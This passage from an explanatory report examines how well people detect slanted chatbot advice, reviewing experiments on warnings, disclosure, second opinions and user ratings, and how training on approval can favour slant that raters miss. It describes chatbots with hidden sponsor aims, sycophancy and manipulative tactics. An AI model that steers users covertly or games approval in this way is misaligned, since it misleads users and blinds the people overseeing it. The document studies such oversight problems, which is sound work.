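The other task covered obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Biased chatbots often changed people's opinions here too, including those of people from the opposite party. But on the two subjects that liberals usually support, the left-leaning chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral chatbot had already moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, so the biased one could add little.

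A chatbot can shift opinions even if nobody has given it an aim. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a larger test with 1,912 people, some of whom read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries of two historical events, a general strike and a student protest. Although the summaries were accurate, these readers' opinions of the events were slightly more liberal than those of people who read Wikipedia's entries. The effect was about the difference between a moderate and a somewhat liberal stance. Summaries with deliberate conservative slant significantly affected only conservatives, so readers in that experiment were harder to sway against their own politics than Fisher and colleagues' participants. Reading a summary is less involving than having a conversation, which may explain some of the difference.

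Biased writing tools can influence people without giving advice. In experiments published in *Science Advances* in 2026, more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with an AI that suggested how to continue their text. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, their essays took on the AI's slant and their opinions shifted the same way. Neuroscience News describes participants as completely unaware of the influence, while Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, says only that it often bypasses awareness. People who accept a suggestion have, in a sense, made the argument themselves, so they have no adviser to suspect.

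The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither stopped their opinions from shifting.

### What makes people notice

People responded to the chatbots' manner, and more of them noticed the slant when the chatbots behaved more like salespeople. More people reported bias when the models praised sponsored books heavily, and more volunteered suspicions about purchases when the adviser had a set of tactics, although that second comparison rests on 5 people against 11. Readers of sycophantic conversations distrusted fawning but hardly minded one-sided agreement.

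A chatbot's manner is a poor guide to how much harm it does. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot without tactics did about as much harm as the one with them, and participants suspected it less.

The physicians' results suggest that expertise doesn't help much either. The physicians could judge each suggestion on its medical merits, but to recognise the steering they needed to see a pattern across the suggestions, and nothing had prompted them to look for one.

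### Whether noticing protects people

Fisher and colleagues report that participants who recognised the chatbot's bias were influenced as much as those who didn't. Knowing more about AI was associated with slightly less influence. Neither result shows cause and effect, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to recognise the bias or to know more about AI. Those who recognised the bias may have been the ones who disagreed most with the chatbot, and so could move furthest towards its position. If so, recognising the bias could have protected them somewhat, even though they were influenced as much as the other participants.

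The labels in the book experiment seem to provide stronger evidence because the researchers assigned them. The labels and warning made more people notice, but sponsored choices fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a significant drop. Noticing may still be useful despite this result.

Suppose noticing protects people completely, so that those who notice choose a sponsored book only as often as people in the placement condition, 26.8% of the time. Under open persuasion, 22.3% of people noticed. The remaining 77.7% must then have chosen a sponsored book about 71.1% of the time to produce the overall figure of 61.2%. Under labelled persuasion, at least 35.1% reported bias, because the detection score can't be higher than the share of people who report it. If exactly 35.1% did, the expected share of sponsored choices is

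0.351 × 26.8 + 0.649 × 71.1 ≈ 55.5

This closely matches the observed figure, partly by luck, since more than 35.1% may have reported bias and the data are also compatible with noticing having no effect. But a label that makes only a few more people notice bias can't change the average much, however well noticing protects them.

The failure of warnings about writing suggestions is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A person can believe a general warning that an AI is biased and still not notice when a particular suggestion slants what they write. Those who learned of the bias afterwards had specific information, but they had already written the essay.

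People who notice slant in time may still have little other information to rely on. On the obscure subjects in Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about 81% of participants began by asking the chatbot what the subject was. Someone who then realised that the chatbot leaned to the right would know which way to correct, but everything they had just learned about covenant marriage would still have come from it. Similarly, the shoppers who realised that the chatbot was pushing one book had to choose among four others that it had described as briefly and unenthusiastically as it could.

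## Whether warnings, labels and second opinions help

A good remedy helps people tell slanted advice from unslanted advice. People lose the benefit of good advice if a remedy only makes them trust all advisers less.

Take the hypothetical group from earlier, who call 30% of slanted recommendations and 10% of unslanted ones slanted. One remedy is a poster telling them to trust nobody. Another is a lesson in asking what an adviser has left out. In this invented example, both double the hit rate, and one adviser in 20 is slanted:

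| | No remedy | Poster | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| Correct accusations, per 1,000 recommendations | 15 of 110 (14%) | 30 of 325 (9%) | 30 of 125 (24%) |

If a study gave everybody slanted advice, the poster and the lesson would look equally good. Many experiments have the same problem because they measure how far people follow advice rather than whether they call it slanted.

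### Warnings about biased chatbots

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, then tried to change the participant's mind over three rounds of conversation.

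Before the conversation, some participants saw no message, and some saw a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In a stronger version of this warning, Republicans also read that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

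Among people who saw no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder party warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings made ChatGPT 23% and 28% less persuasive. Without a message, 34% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. The general notice had no detectable effect.

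ChatGPT was right by the economists' standard, so the party warnings helped people keep their misconceptions. No participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a falsehood, so it is unclear whether the warnings would have reduced the influence of false arguments more than that of true ones.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that a warning can work even if it gives people no useful information about which way a chatbot leans. They used only true facts but gave Republicans and Democrats opposite impressions of the same model, and the effect did not differ significantly between the parties. A politician could use the same method to discredit an honest chatbot.

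Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, but they were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

Other experiments have warned people about a chatbot's aims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Of the people who saw this disclosure, 79% remembered it, and of those who saw only a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, 98% remembered the label. But 29% of people who saw no label said they had seen one, so studies that ask whether people noticed a label need a comparison group that saw none.

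*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a warning before the conversation helped people resist persuasion. In one of its studies, some participants also learned about the particular motives of the model they were about to talk to, which should be more useful than a general warning about AI. But because the chatbots were instructed to persuade, the results don't show whether people became more discerning or just less trusting.

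### Disclosing a conflict when the advice is sound

In the coin-jar experiment, advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their conflict. To separate disclosure's effect on listeners from its effect on advisers, *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated the task online with 743 people and simulated advisers. Participants saw photographs of six jars of coins and read advice taken from the original experiment's averages. Robertson measured their errors against what advisers without a conflict had privately believed the jars were worth.

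| Advice | What participants learned about the adviser's pay | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $9.76 |
| Sound | Rewarded accuracy | $3.56 |
| Sound | Nothing | $4.71 |
| Sound | Rewarded high estimates | $4.77 |
| Inflated | Nothing | $4.85 |
| More inflated | Rewarded high estimates | $6.49 |

Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest often still give sound advice. Robertson imagines a doctor who, without a financial interest, would recommend surgery to 70% of patients with some condition, but who recommends it to 85% because surgery pays. Of every 85 patients who hear this recommendation, 70 would have heard it from a disinterested doctor. All 85 get the same disclosure, so they can't use it to tell whether their own recommendation is due to the conflict.

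Robertson's experiment gives better evidence that people who get sound advice benefit from learning that their adviser has no conflict of interest than that they are harmed by learning about one. When they read that the adviser's pay rewarded high estimates, their average error was $1.21 larger than when they read that it rewarded accuracy, but only six cents larger than when they were told nothing about the adviser's incentives. Participants seem to have been about as wary of an adviser whose incentives they didn't know as of one with a known conflict. Robertson concludes from the $1.21 difference that disclosure harms people who get sound advice, but a conflicted adviser cannot truthfully claim to be paid for accuracy, so the realistic alternative to disclosure is saying nothing.

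Sah and Feiler (2020) found in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* that disclosure reduces trust in honest advisers, though less so if clients learn that the conflict arose from something outside the adviser's control. But disclosure can increase trust in an adviser who recommends something against their own interest. If a shop earns more on the Aster protection plan, a customer who knows this has good reason to believe an employee who recommends the Boreal plan instead. Disclosure can therefore help people decide which recommendations to trust, provided they learn which option benefits the adviser.

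Some listeners take disclosure itself as a sign of honesty. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, had people read an email from an insurance agent about two identical car policies from different companies. The agent recommended one, supposedly for better customer service. People discounted the recommendation if the agent disclosed a higher commission on that policy. If the email also said that the law required the disclosure, they discounted the recommendation further and trusted the agent less.

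Participants' distrust of the agent was reasonable, since obeying the law is weak evidence of honesty. But they lost nothing by it, because the two policies were identical. The extra sentence might put people off sound advice, and the experiment could not show whether it does.

### Telling people the size of the bias

Telling people how much advisers exaggerate did not significantly improve their estimates in Robertson's experiment, though it should have if people correct too little because they don't know the amount. Robertson told some participants that advisers paid for high estimates gave figures $7.68 higher, on average, than advisers paid for accuracy. These participants' estimates were off by an average of $6.95, compared with $6.49 for participants told only about the conflict of interest, a difference that was not significant.

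They could have done far better by subtracting $7.68 from the advice on each of Robertson's six jars, which gives an average error of about $2.54, lower than any group achieved. A few participants said they had adjusted the advice in roughly this way. Others said they had ignored the adviser because knowing the size of the bias convinced them the advice was worthless. That was a mistake, because people who received no advice had the largest errors.

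Some participants benefited, which the average does not show. Robertson counted how many did at least as well as the median person whose adviser was paid for accuracy. Of those who learned only about the conflict, 11% did, compared with 21% of those who also learned the size of the bias, although the difference was only marginally significant. Learning the size of the bias apparently helped people who knew how to use it and led others to throw away useful information.

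Robertson suggests that regulators could estimate such figures by comparing the recommendations of advisers with and without conflicts. An auditor could test a chatbot in a similar way, by asking it the same questions with and without a sponsor's instructions. But most advice isn't a number, so people can't correct it by subtracting the bias. A shopper who learns that sponsorship makes a chatbot recommend Aster 30 percentage points more often still doesn't know which plan is better.

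### A second adviser

Robertson's participants did best when they had a second adviser, and disclosure was much more useful when it helped them choose between the two. Participants who received one sound and one inflated estimate, without learning how the advisers were paid, had an average error of $3.97. When they learned how both were paid, the average error fell to $2.75, even though the conflicted adviser's estimate was now more inflated. That is 58% lower than the error of people who had only the conflicted adviser and the disclosure. (Robertson reports 53%, which does not match the averages in the article.)

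The order of the advice also mattered. The $2.75 average error was for people who read the sound advice last, and those who read it first had an average error of $3.56.

Participants got the second adviser free, without having to ask. If they'd had to ask, they might not have thought they needed one, because those with no adviser were the most confident, rating their confidence at 6.07 out of 10. Those with two advisers and full disclosure were the least confident, at 4.69, although they were the most accurate.

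A second opinion can also change what the first adviser says. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, showed advisers a grid of 900 dots, 301 of them filled in. The person they advised saw only nine dots and had to estimate how many were filled in across the whole grid. The first adviser knew the exact number but earned more if the estimate was too high. The second had to judge the number by eye and earned money only if the estimate was accurate.

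First advisers who knew there was a second adviser exaggerated by 173 dots on average, compared with 105 for those who had no second adviser or did not know about one. They also admitted caring less about helping. Still, 48% of people with two advisers estimated within ten dots of the truth, compared with 29% of those who had only the conflicted adviser.

In another experiment, people could buy a second opinion for $2. This option raised the first advisers' average exaggeration from 112 dots to 173. Of the people who had the option, 71% bought a second opinion, and 48% of these buyers were accurate, compared with 20% of those who declined. But the fee offset the benefit, so buyers did not end up with more money. People who trusted the first adviser more were less likely to buy, which suggests that a convincing slanted adviser may discourage clients from seeking a second opinion.

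First advisers exaggerated much less when the second opinion was accurate and cheap than when it was poor and expensive. When the second adviser knew the exact number and charged 50 cents, first advisers exaggerated by 70 dots on average, and 80% of the people they advised were accurate. When the second adviser had seen the grid for ten seconds and charged $3, first advisers exaggerated by 157 dots, and 9% of the people they advised were accurate. Advisers have reason to be careful when they expect a client to discover the truth, but a poor or expensive second opinion may just give them an excuse to exaggerate.

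### Tools for checking a chatbot's answers

A tool that checks claims could provide some of the benefits of a second adviser. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask an AI health assistant a question, and it always gave false information. Some participants could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, some had to click it before continuing, some saw only a small warning icon, and the rest had no tool or warning.

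In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that nearly half of the people who could choose whether to check the assistant's claims did so. Only people who clicked the button, not those who just saw the icon, trusted the assistant less, and they were also less likely to accept its false claims. One of these claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, so many people left even remarkable claims unchecked.

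Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that people were more likely to check an AI search engine's answer if they were sceptical about its accuracy. Prompts to check did not make checking more likely, and could even reduce critical scrutiny. A prompt may reassure people that they can check, so they feel less need to.

Unlike a general warning, a good checking tool gives different results for true and false claims, so it should help people tell them apart. But Liao and Sundar's assistant was always wrong, so their experiment didn't test whether people would keep trusting sound answers after checking them.

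### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Psychologists have already had to deal with false alarms in research on misinformation. Many have tried "inoculation", which teaches people about manipulative techniques before they meet them. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a 2023 reanalysis that used signal detection theory to challenge studies that seemed to show inoculation works. People who call more fake headlines fake after training may just have become readier to call any headline fake. Later meta-analyses found that inoculation does improve people's ability to tell true from false.

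Among the experiments on persuasion by AI, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) comes closest to testing for the same improvement. Participants learned about language models by playing the role of one as it went through training. Afterwards, they resisted potentially manipulative persuasion more and saw ethical recommendations from AI more favourably. A good remedy should produce this pattern, although opinions of how ethical a chatbot seems don't measure hit and false-alarm rates. Participants' ratings of their AI literacy and trust did not explain the effect, so asking people whether they feel better informed would be a poor way to evaluate such training.

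The tool in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics during a conversation. Participants with and without the tool talked to the same manipulative chatbot, so the study cannot show whether the labels would also make them suspicious of an honest one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tests similar alerts and measures separately whether people recognise manipulation and whether they go along with it. It also counts alerts about harmless messages as false positives. These errors matter because people who rely on such a tool will tend to follow its mistakes, as Skitka's students did with their automated aid.

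People may also learn little from software that does the detecting for them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines with images were real or fake and discussing their answers with an AI. The conversations reduced belief in false items but did not give people a lasting ability to spot them.

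### Making bad advice costly

Some remedies improve the advice itself, so people can benefit without getting better at detecting slant. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) paired 202 students as advisers and investors. The investor had to guess a number between 1 and 100 and could bet on being right. The adviser knew the number was between 26 and 50, so an honest estimate was about 38. If the investor placed a bet, the adviser earned more the higher the investor's guess.

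Some investors could also arrange a penalty in advance. If their bet failed, they would pay 10 points, and the adviser would lose 25 if the advice had been more than 10 away from the true number. The investor gained nothing from this except the satisfaction of punishing the adviser. The average results were:

| | Distance of advice from 38 | Error in investor's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Pay hidden, no penalty | 20 | 22 |
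| Pay hidden, penalty available | 20 | 23 |
| Pay disclosed, no penalty | 15 | 22 |
| Pay disclosed, penalty available | 10 | 14 |

Only 15% of investors who knew about the adviser's pay chose to arrange the penalty, but the possibility of a penalty was enough to improve the advice. The investors were no better at correcting for slant. When they knew the adviser's pay and could arrange a penalty, their guesses differed from the advice by an average of only 3 points, so they did better mainly because the advice was better.

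However, the experimenters knew the true number and always punished bad advice. A real adviser can blame a bad outcome on luck, and one who has misled a customer using only true statements may be hard to punish.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can weaken other restraints on advisers. In a coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy found in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that the prospect of client ratings restrained advisers only when they did not have to disclose their conflict. Advisers who had to disclose skewed their estimates despite the ratings, perhaps because everyone now expected them to. But disclosure can also lead advisers to avoid conflicts, as Sah and Loewenstein found in three experiments in *Nothing to Declare*. That protects clients without requiring anything of them, but only if the adviser can turn the conflict down.

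### What each remedy asks of the user

The remedies ask quite different things of the shopper whose chatbot recommends Aster without mentioning liquid damage:

| Remedy | What the shopper needs to do | How it would probably work here |
|---|---|---|
| General warning about AI | Notice which part of the advice is slanted | Gives no hint about liquid damage |
| Disclosure that the seller earns more on Aster | Judge how far this has affected the advice | Reveals which way the advice leans, but not what is missing |
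| Tool that checks claims | Use it | Confirms that everything the chatbot wrote about Aster is true |
| Training in spotting manipulation | Remember it while shopping | Helps if the shopper thinks to ask what Boreal does better |
| Independent second opinion | Look for one and recognise that it is independent | Would probably mention liquid damage |
| Penalty for slanted advice | Nothing, if someone else enforces it | Helps if an investigator can show that the omission was misleading |

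A second opinion is the most promising remedy that shoppers can use themselves, because they don't have to detect the slant or know its size. It is also easy to get from another chatbot, but the two chatbots may run on the same model or have the same sponsor, and a shopper usually can't tell. The second chatbot may also agree with a shopper who says they are leaning toward Aster. It would be better to ask it to compare the two plans without revealing which one the first chatbot recommended.

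## What user ratings and complaints can reveal

A company that runs a chatbot can also look for slant in its users' feedback, without needing any single user to be good at detecting it. If people who get slanted answers complain even slightly more often than people who get unslanted ones, the difference should show up once enough people have used the product.

For complaints to work as an oversight signal, meaning a measurement of whether an AI system behaves as it should, five things have to be true:

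1. Some users notice the slant.
2. They attribute what they noticed to the chatbot.
3. They report it.
4. They report slanted answers more often than unslanted ones.
5. Someone compares the two rates.

Ratings demand a little less, because a user who is vaguely dissatisfied may give a lower rating without suspecting anything.

### How weak signals add up

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 97.5% of participants with a purchase to make called the neutral adviser helpful, and 86.8% said the same of the adviser with a hidden aim. Both scores look good, and one person's rating gives almost no clue as to which adviser they had. The number of ratings of each adviser that a company would need to tell them apart is approximately

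n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of users who call each adviser helpful. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference between two equally good advisers to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size. The part in square brackets reflects how much ratings vary by chance. For these two advisers,

n = 7.85 × (0.024 + 0.115) / 0.107² ≈ 95

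So about 95 ratings of each would usually be enough, even though roughly seven in eight users of the slanted adviser were happy with it. The best argument for user feedback is that poor individual detection doesn't matter much if the company can average over many people.

The number of ratings needed depends heavily on the size of the gap, which Sabour and colleagues estimated from only about 40 people per group. If the true gap were half as large, the company would need about 265 ratings of each adviser. For emotional problems, the two helpfulness scores differed by only 0.7 percentage points, and detecting that gap would take roughly 37,000 ratings of each.

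Users may sometimes rate a slanted chatbot as highly as one without the slant. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people found a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgments about as likable and convincing as a control version. The researchers infer that participants were unaware of the influence, but that is a stretch because people can like an adviser they suspect. A sample of 53 could also have missed a small difference, but if users really do like both versions equally, collecting more ratings won't reveal the slant.

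### What users blame

In almost every experiment that asks about slant, some people notice it, but fewer conclude that the chatbot was steering them. Dozens of the physicians who worked with a model that steered them noticed something odd about it, but only two reported suspecting this. The others might have told the hospital that the tool was unreliable.

Even after a warning, people tend to dispute a chatbot's claims rather than question its motives. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. For 238 of them, the interface displayed warnings about the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. The researchers sorted these participants' 1,927 messages by type. Participants disputed the content of the advice in 28.4%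 of messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in 4.6%. In 40.5%, they continued the conversation without resisting.

A company that searched its complaints for words such as "biased" would therefore miss most of the relevant ones. If it counted every complaint instead, it would include many that have nothing to do with slant. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers badly written requests and refusals by the model as other possible causes of negative feedback.

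Delay makes it even harder to trace a bad outcome to the advice. Someone who buys the Aster protection plan on a chatbot's advice may not spill coffee on the laptop for a year. By then they will probably blame the insurer, or themselves for not reading the policy.

### How few users give feedback

Most users never rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a programming assistant, for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 0.6% of its answers, in about 2% of conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users give a heart to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users also rarely comment on answers in the conversation itself. In the data behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of users' messages contained positive feedback, because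 satisfied users often just leave.

The few users who write comments seldom do so to raise a concern about bias or ethics. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. Among the 152 who had written comments, expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. Most wanted to help develop the system, comment on their own use of it or report a technical fault. Of the 78 respondents who hadn't used the feedback features, about a third didn't know they could. The survey is old and its sample isn't representative, but the low priority of ethical concerns suggests that user comments may reveal little about slant.

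Rare reporting is expensive. Suppose that 15% of people who get slanted advice think it is slanted, compared with 5% of people who get unslanted advice. If the company asked everybody, it would need about 137 responses of each kind to find the difference. Now suppose it waits for complaints, and only one suspicious user in 100 sends one. The complaint rates are then 0.15% and 0.05%, and the number of conversations of each kind that the company needs is

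n = 7.85 × (0.0015 + 0.0005) / 0.001² ≈ 15,700

The users are as perceptive as before, but the company needs more than a hundred times as many of them. From 15,700 conversations of each kind, it could expect about 24 complaints about slanted advice and 8 about unslanted advice.

A popular chatbot has 15,700 conversations in very little time, but the company needs that many about the subject on which the chatbot is slanted. If one conversation in 100,000 is about device-protection plans, collecting that many would take about 1.6 billion conversations. The company also has to know which subject to check. If it checked 1,000 subjects at the 5% level and none of them were slanted, it would get about 50 false alarms. A stricter threshold would avoid nearly all of these but would require about 48,000 conversations of each kind per subject.

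### The missing comparison

These calculations assume that the company has both slanted and unslanted conversations and knows which are which, as experimenters do because they write the instructions. In ordinary use, everyone typically gets the same version of the chatbot, so a complaint rate of 0.15% could mean either that it is slanted or that the subject annoys people. Partisans complain about balanced answers, as research on the hostile media effect would predict, so a fair answer on abortion could easily attract more complaints than a sponsored answer about laptop insurance. Users also react badly to some correct behavior. Han and colleagues found that people tend not to give hearts to refusals, even when the model was right to refuse.

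Companies can create the comparison themselves by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model. Meta did this with three versions of Meta AI and compared how often users gave hearts. One version got hearts 28% more often than the baseline. If the baseline rate was 0.1%, detecting a difference that large takes about 230,000 messages per version, and each version received at least a million prompts.

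A company could use the same method to look for slant by withholding a sponsor's instructions from a random group of users and comparing complaints. This would work only for slant that the company can switch off, because both groups would get any slant the model acquired in training. A company that earns money from the slant also has little reason to run the test or publish the result.

Even a perfect comparison can't remove an error that all users share. Averaging 10,000 ratings typically reduces people's individual errors to a hundredth of their size in a single rating, but it doesn't reduce the shared error. For example, if no shoppers think of liquid damage, 10,000 satisfied shoppers are no better a guide to the Aster plan than ten.

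### How users rate distorting conversations

The best evidence from real use is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The paper used AI classifiers to look for conversations with Claude that could "disempower" the user, either because the conversation could give them false beliefs or because they were handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The most common form was sycophancy, in which Claude confirmed what users already suspected, for example that colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them.

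Sharma and colleagues then ran the classifiers on 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The classifiers marked some conversations as having moderate or severe potential for harm, and others as showing signs that the harm had actually happened. These groups compared with the average as follows:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
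|---|---|
| Could distort the user's beliefs | Above average |
| User hands over moral judgments | Above average |
| User hands over personal decisions | Above average |
| User appears to have adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User appears to have adopted values that aren't their own | Well below average |
| User appears to have acted against their own values or judgment | Well below average |

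Conversations in the first four groups tend to get better ratings than others. An employee who looked for problems in the worst-rated conversations would therefore be less likely to find these than one who read rated conversations at random. Collecting more ratings would only make the company more certain that users liked these conversations.

Anthropic's summary of the study emphasises that ratings fell once people appeared to have acted on what Claude wrote, but this follows largely from the definitions. The classifier counted an action as distorted only if the user also expressed something like regret or resentment, for example after sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted. People who regret following advice naturally rate it badly. The definition of an adopted false belief didn't require regret, and most of these users still held the belief. The ratings are therefore useful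 evidence that users can report a harm they have recognised, but they don't show that users eventually recognise most harms.

The study has other limits. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who seek reassurance may rate any answer generously, though Sharma and colleagues did find the same pattern across different subjects. The classifiers were within one level of human judgments over 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels. Claude also had no sponsor or hidden aim in this study, so the results are good evidence about flattering slant but weak evidence about commercial slant, for which Sabour and colleagues found somewhat lower ratings.

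Trends in ratings can mislead in the same way. The share of thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while potentially disempowering conversations became more common among those that users rated. Someone tracking only the thumbs would have seen a product getting better and missed the increase in these conversations. The product may well have improved, since newer models make fewer basic mistakes, and the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed.

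### Planting slant to calibrate a panel

A company could recruit people who agree to rate answers knowing that some will be deliberately slanted, though not which ones. It would mix the planted answers with known unslanted ones and with real answers from its product, and tell participants afterwards which were planted. This gives it the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F that ordinary feedback lacks. If s is the share of real answers that are slanted, then

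share of real answers called slanted = H × s + F × (1 − s)

s = (share called slanted − F) / (H − F)

If the panel has a hit rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it calls 6% of the real answers slanted, the company can estimate that 10% of them are. A poor panel can therefore give a useful estimate, but only if the company knows precisely how poor it is. If the true false-alarm rate were 6%, the same result would mean that none of the real answers were slanted. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 ratings of answers known to be unslanted.

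Recruiting people also solves the problem of rare reporting. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent for genetic analysis in which researchers asked participants for feedback and received 96 submissions for 111 conversations.

The panel would be more suspicious than ordinary users, but equally suspicious of the planted and the real answers, so the estimate would still hold. The larger risk is that real slant differs from the planted kind. People who catch a sales pitch may miss an omission, and they will probably miss answers slanted toward their own opinions. The company would have to plant each kind of slant and measure its hit rate separately. It would also need answers it knows to be unslanted, which are much easier to write about laptop insurance than about abortion.

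### Asking again later

Users can judge advice better once they know more about it. At the end of the DISARM experiment, the researchers told participants the chatbot's goal and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups. On three of the five questions, they fell more among participants who had used the ordinary interface, many of whom were learning about the manipulation for the first time.

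Telling users about a chatbot's hidden aim before they rate it helps researchers find out how much people mind being manipulated, but it can't uncover a slant that the company doesn't know about. People may also mark down any adviser after hearing that it manipulated them, however good its advice was. Researchers could improve the experiment by including an honest chatbot and telling its users that it had no hidden aim.

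Waiting for the outcome avoids this problem, because customers learn of the slant from events rather than from the experimenter. A retailer could ask customers to rate the chatbot's advice again after their first insurance claim. The interface would have to allow a second rating, and Cooper and Zafiroglu note that ChatGPT's users couldn't change their feedback after sending it.

However, people learn nothing from many outcomes. The investors who chose the wrong fund provider in Greubel and colleagues' experiment typically lost a few pence, and none of them saw what the other provider would have paid. A lucky customer who never spills anything will stay happy with Aster. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs would presumably give the same high rating a month later.

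### Opposed raters and expert audits

On political subjects, a company that knows its raters' political views can look for gaps in approval between the two sides. Only about 50 raters from each side would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one Stray and colleagues found for one-sided answers. But this comparison won't reveal slant toward a sponsor's interest if both sides care equally little about that interest.

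Experts also disagree about what counts as manipulation. Two of the researchers who built DISARM independently labelled the tactics and incentives in 100 chatbot replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49. An AI classifier's agreement with them was only between 0.01 and 0.11. The researchers abandoned detection and instead gave their interface access to the manipulative chatbot's own plans, which no outside auditor could do with a real product.

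Auditors can check recommendations more easily than tactics. Whether Aster covers liquid damage is a matter of fact, so two auditors who read the policy should agree. Auditors can also vary one detail of a question at a time, as in tests for sycophancy, which gives them the comparison that ordinary feedback lacks.

Outsiders need access to real conversations to know which questions are worth asking. Anthropic has let three research institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude, with a tool that reports patterns across millions of conversations while protecting users' privacy. Outside researchers with this kind of access could also compare the rates, though Anthropic still decides who gets it.

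User complaints can help auditors choose where to start. A handful of complaints about Aster wouldn't establish that a chatbot is slanted, because they might all come from people who had bad luck. But an auditor who read the complaints could look up both plans, ask the chatbot fifty times to compare them, and count how often it mentioned liquid damage.

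## What happens when AI systems are trained on user approval

Monitoring ratings doesn't change a chatbot, but many developers also train chatbots on ratings from users or paid raters, which changes the chatbot in whatever way raises those ratings. Training weakens the kinds of slant that raters notice and dislike, but it can strengthen the kinds they enjoy without noticing. Ratings might otherwise have revealed slant, but they rise in both cases, so an increase doesn't show whether the chatbot has become less slanted.

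### From ratings to training

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. A model first learns to continue text, then to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Approval comes in at the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which typically has four steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, or give single answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
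2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict these judgments. It can then score answers that nobody has rated.
3. The chatbot answers many requests, and the reward model scores the answers.
4. The training software makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

For comparisons, the reward model usually learns scores that fit this formula:

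chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's score will be about 0.41 higher than B's. The score doesn't reflect why people preferred an answer, so one preferred for being flattering gets the same advantage as one preferred by the same margin for being accurate.

### How many people have to notice

Suppose an honest answer earns an average approval of 0.70. A slanted answer earns 0.80 from users who don't notice the slant and 0.30 from users who do. If a share q of users notice, the slanted answer's average approval is

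0.80(1 − q) + 0.30q = 0.80 − 0.50q

This is above 0.70 whenever q is below 0.20, so training favours the slanted answer if fewer than 20% of users notice. The approval figures are invented, but measured noticing rates fall on both sides of that threshold. The rates below come from the experiments with sponsored books and with advisers that promoted a worse option:

| Slanted advice | Share who noticed | Average approval in the model |
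|---|---|---|
| Books, open persuasion | 22.3% | 0.69 |
| Books, concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 0.73 |
| Purchases, hidden aim | 13.2% | 0.73 |
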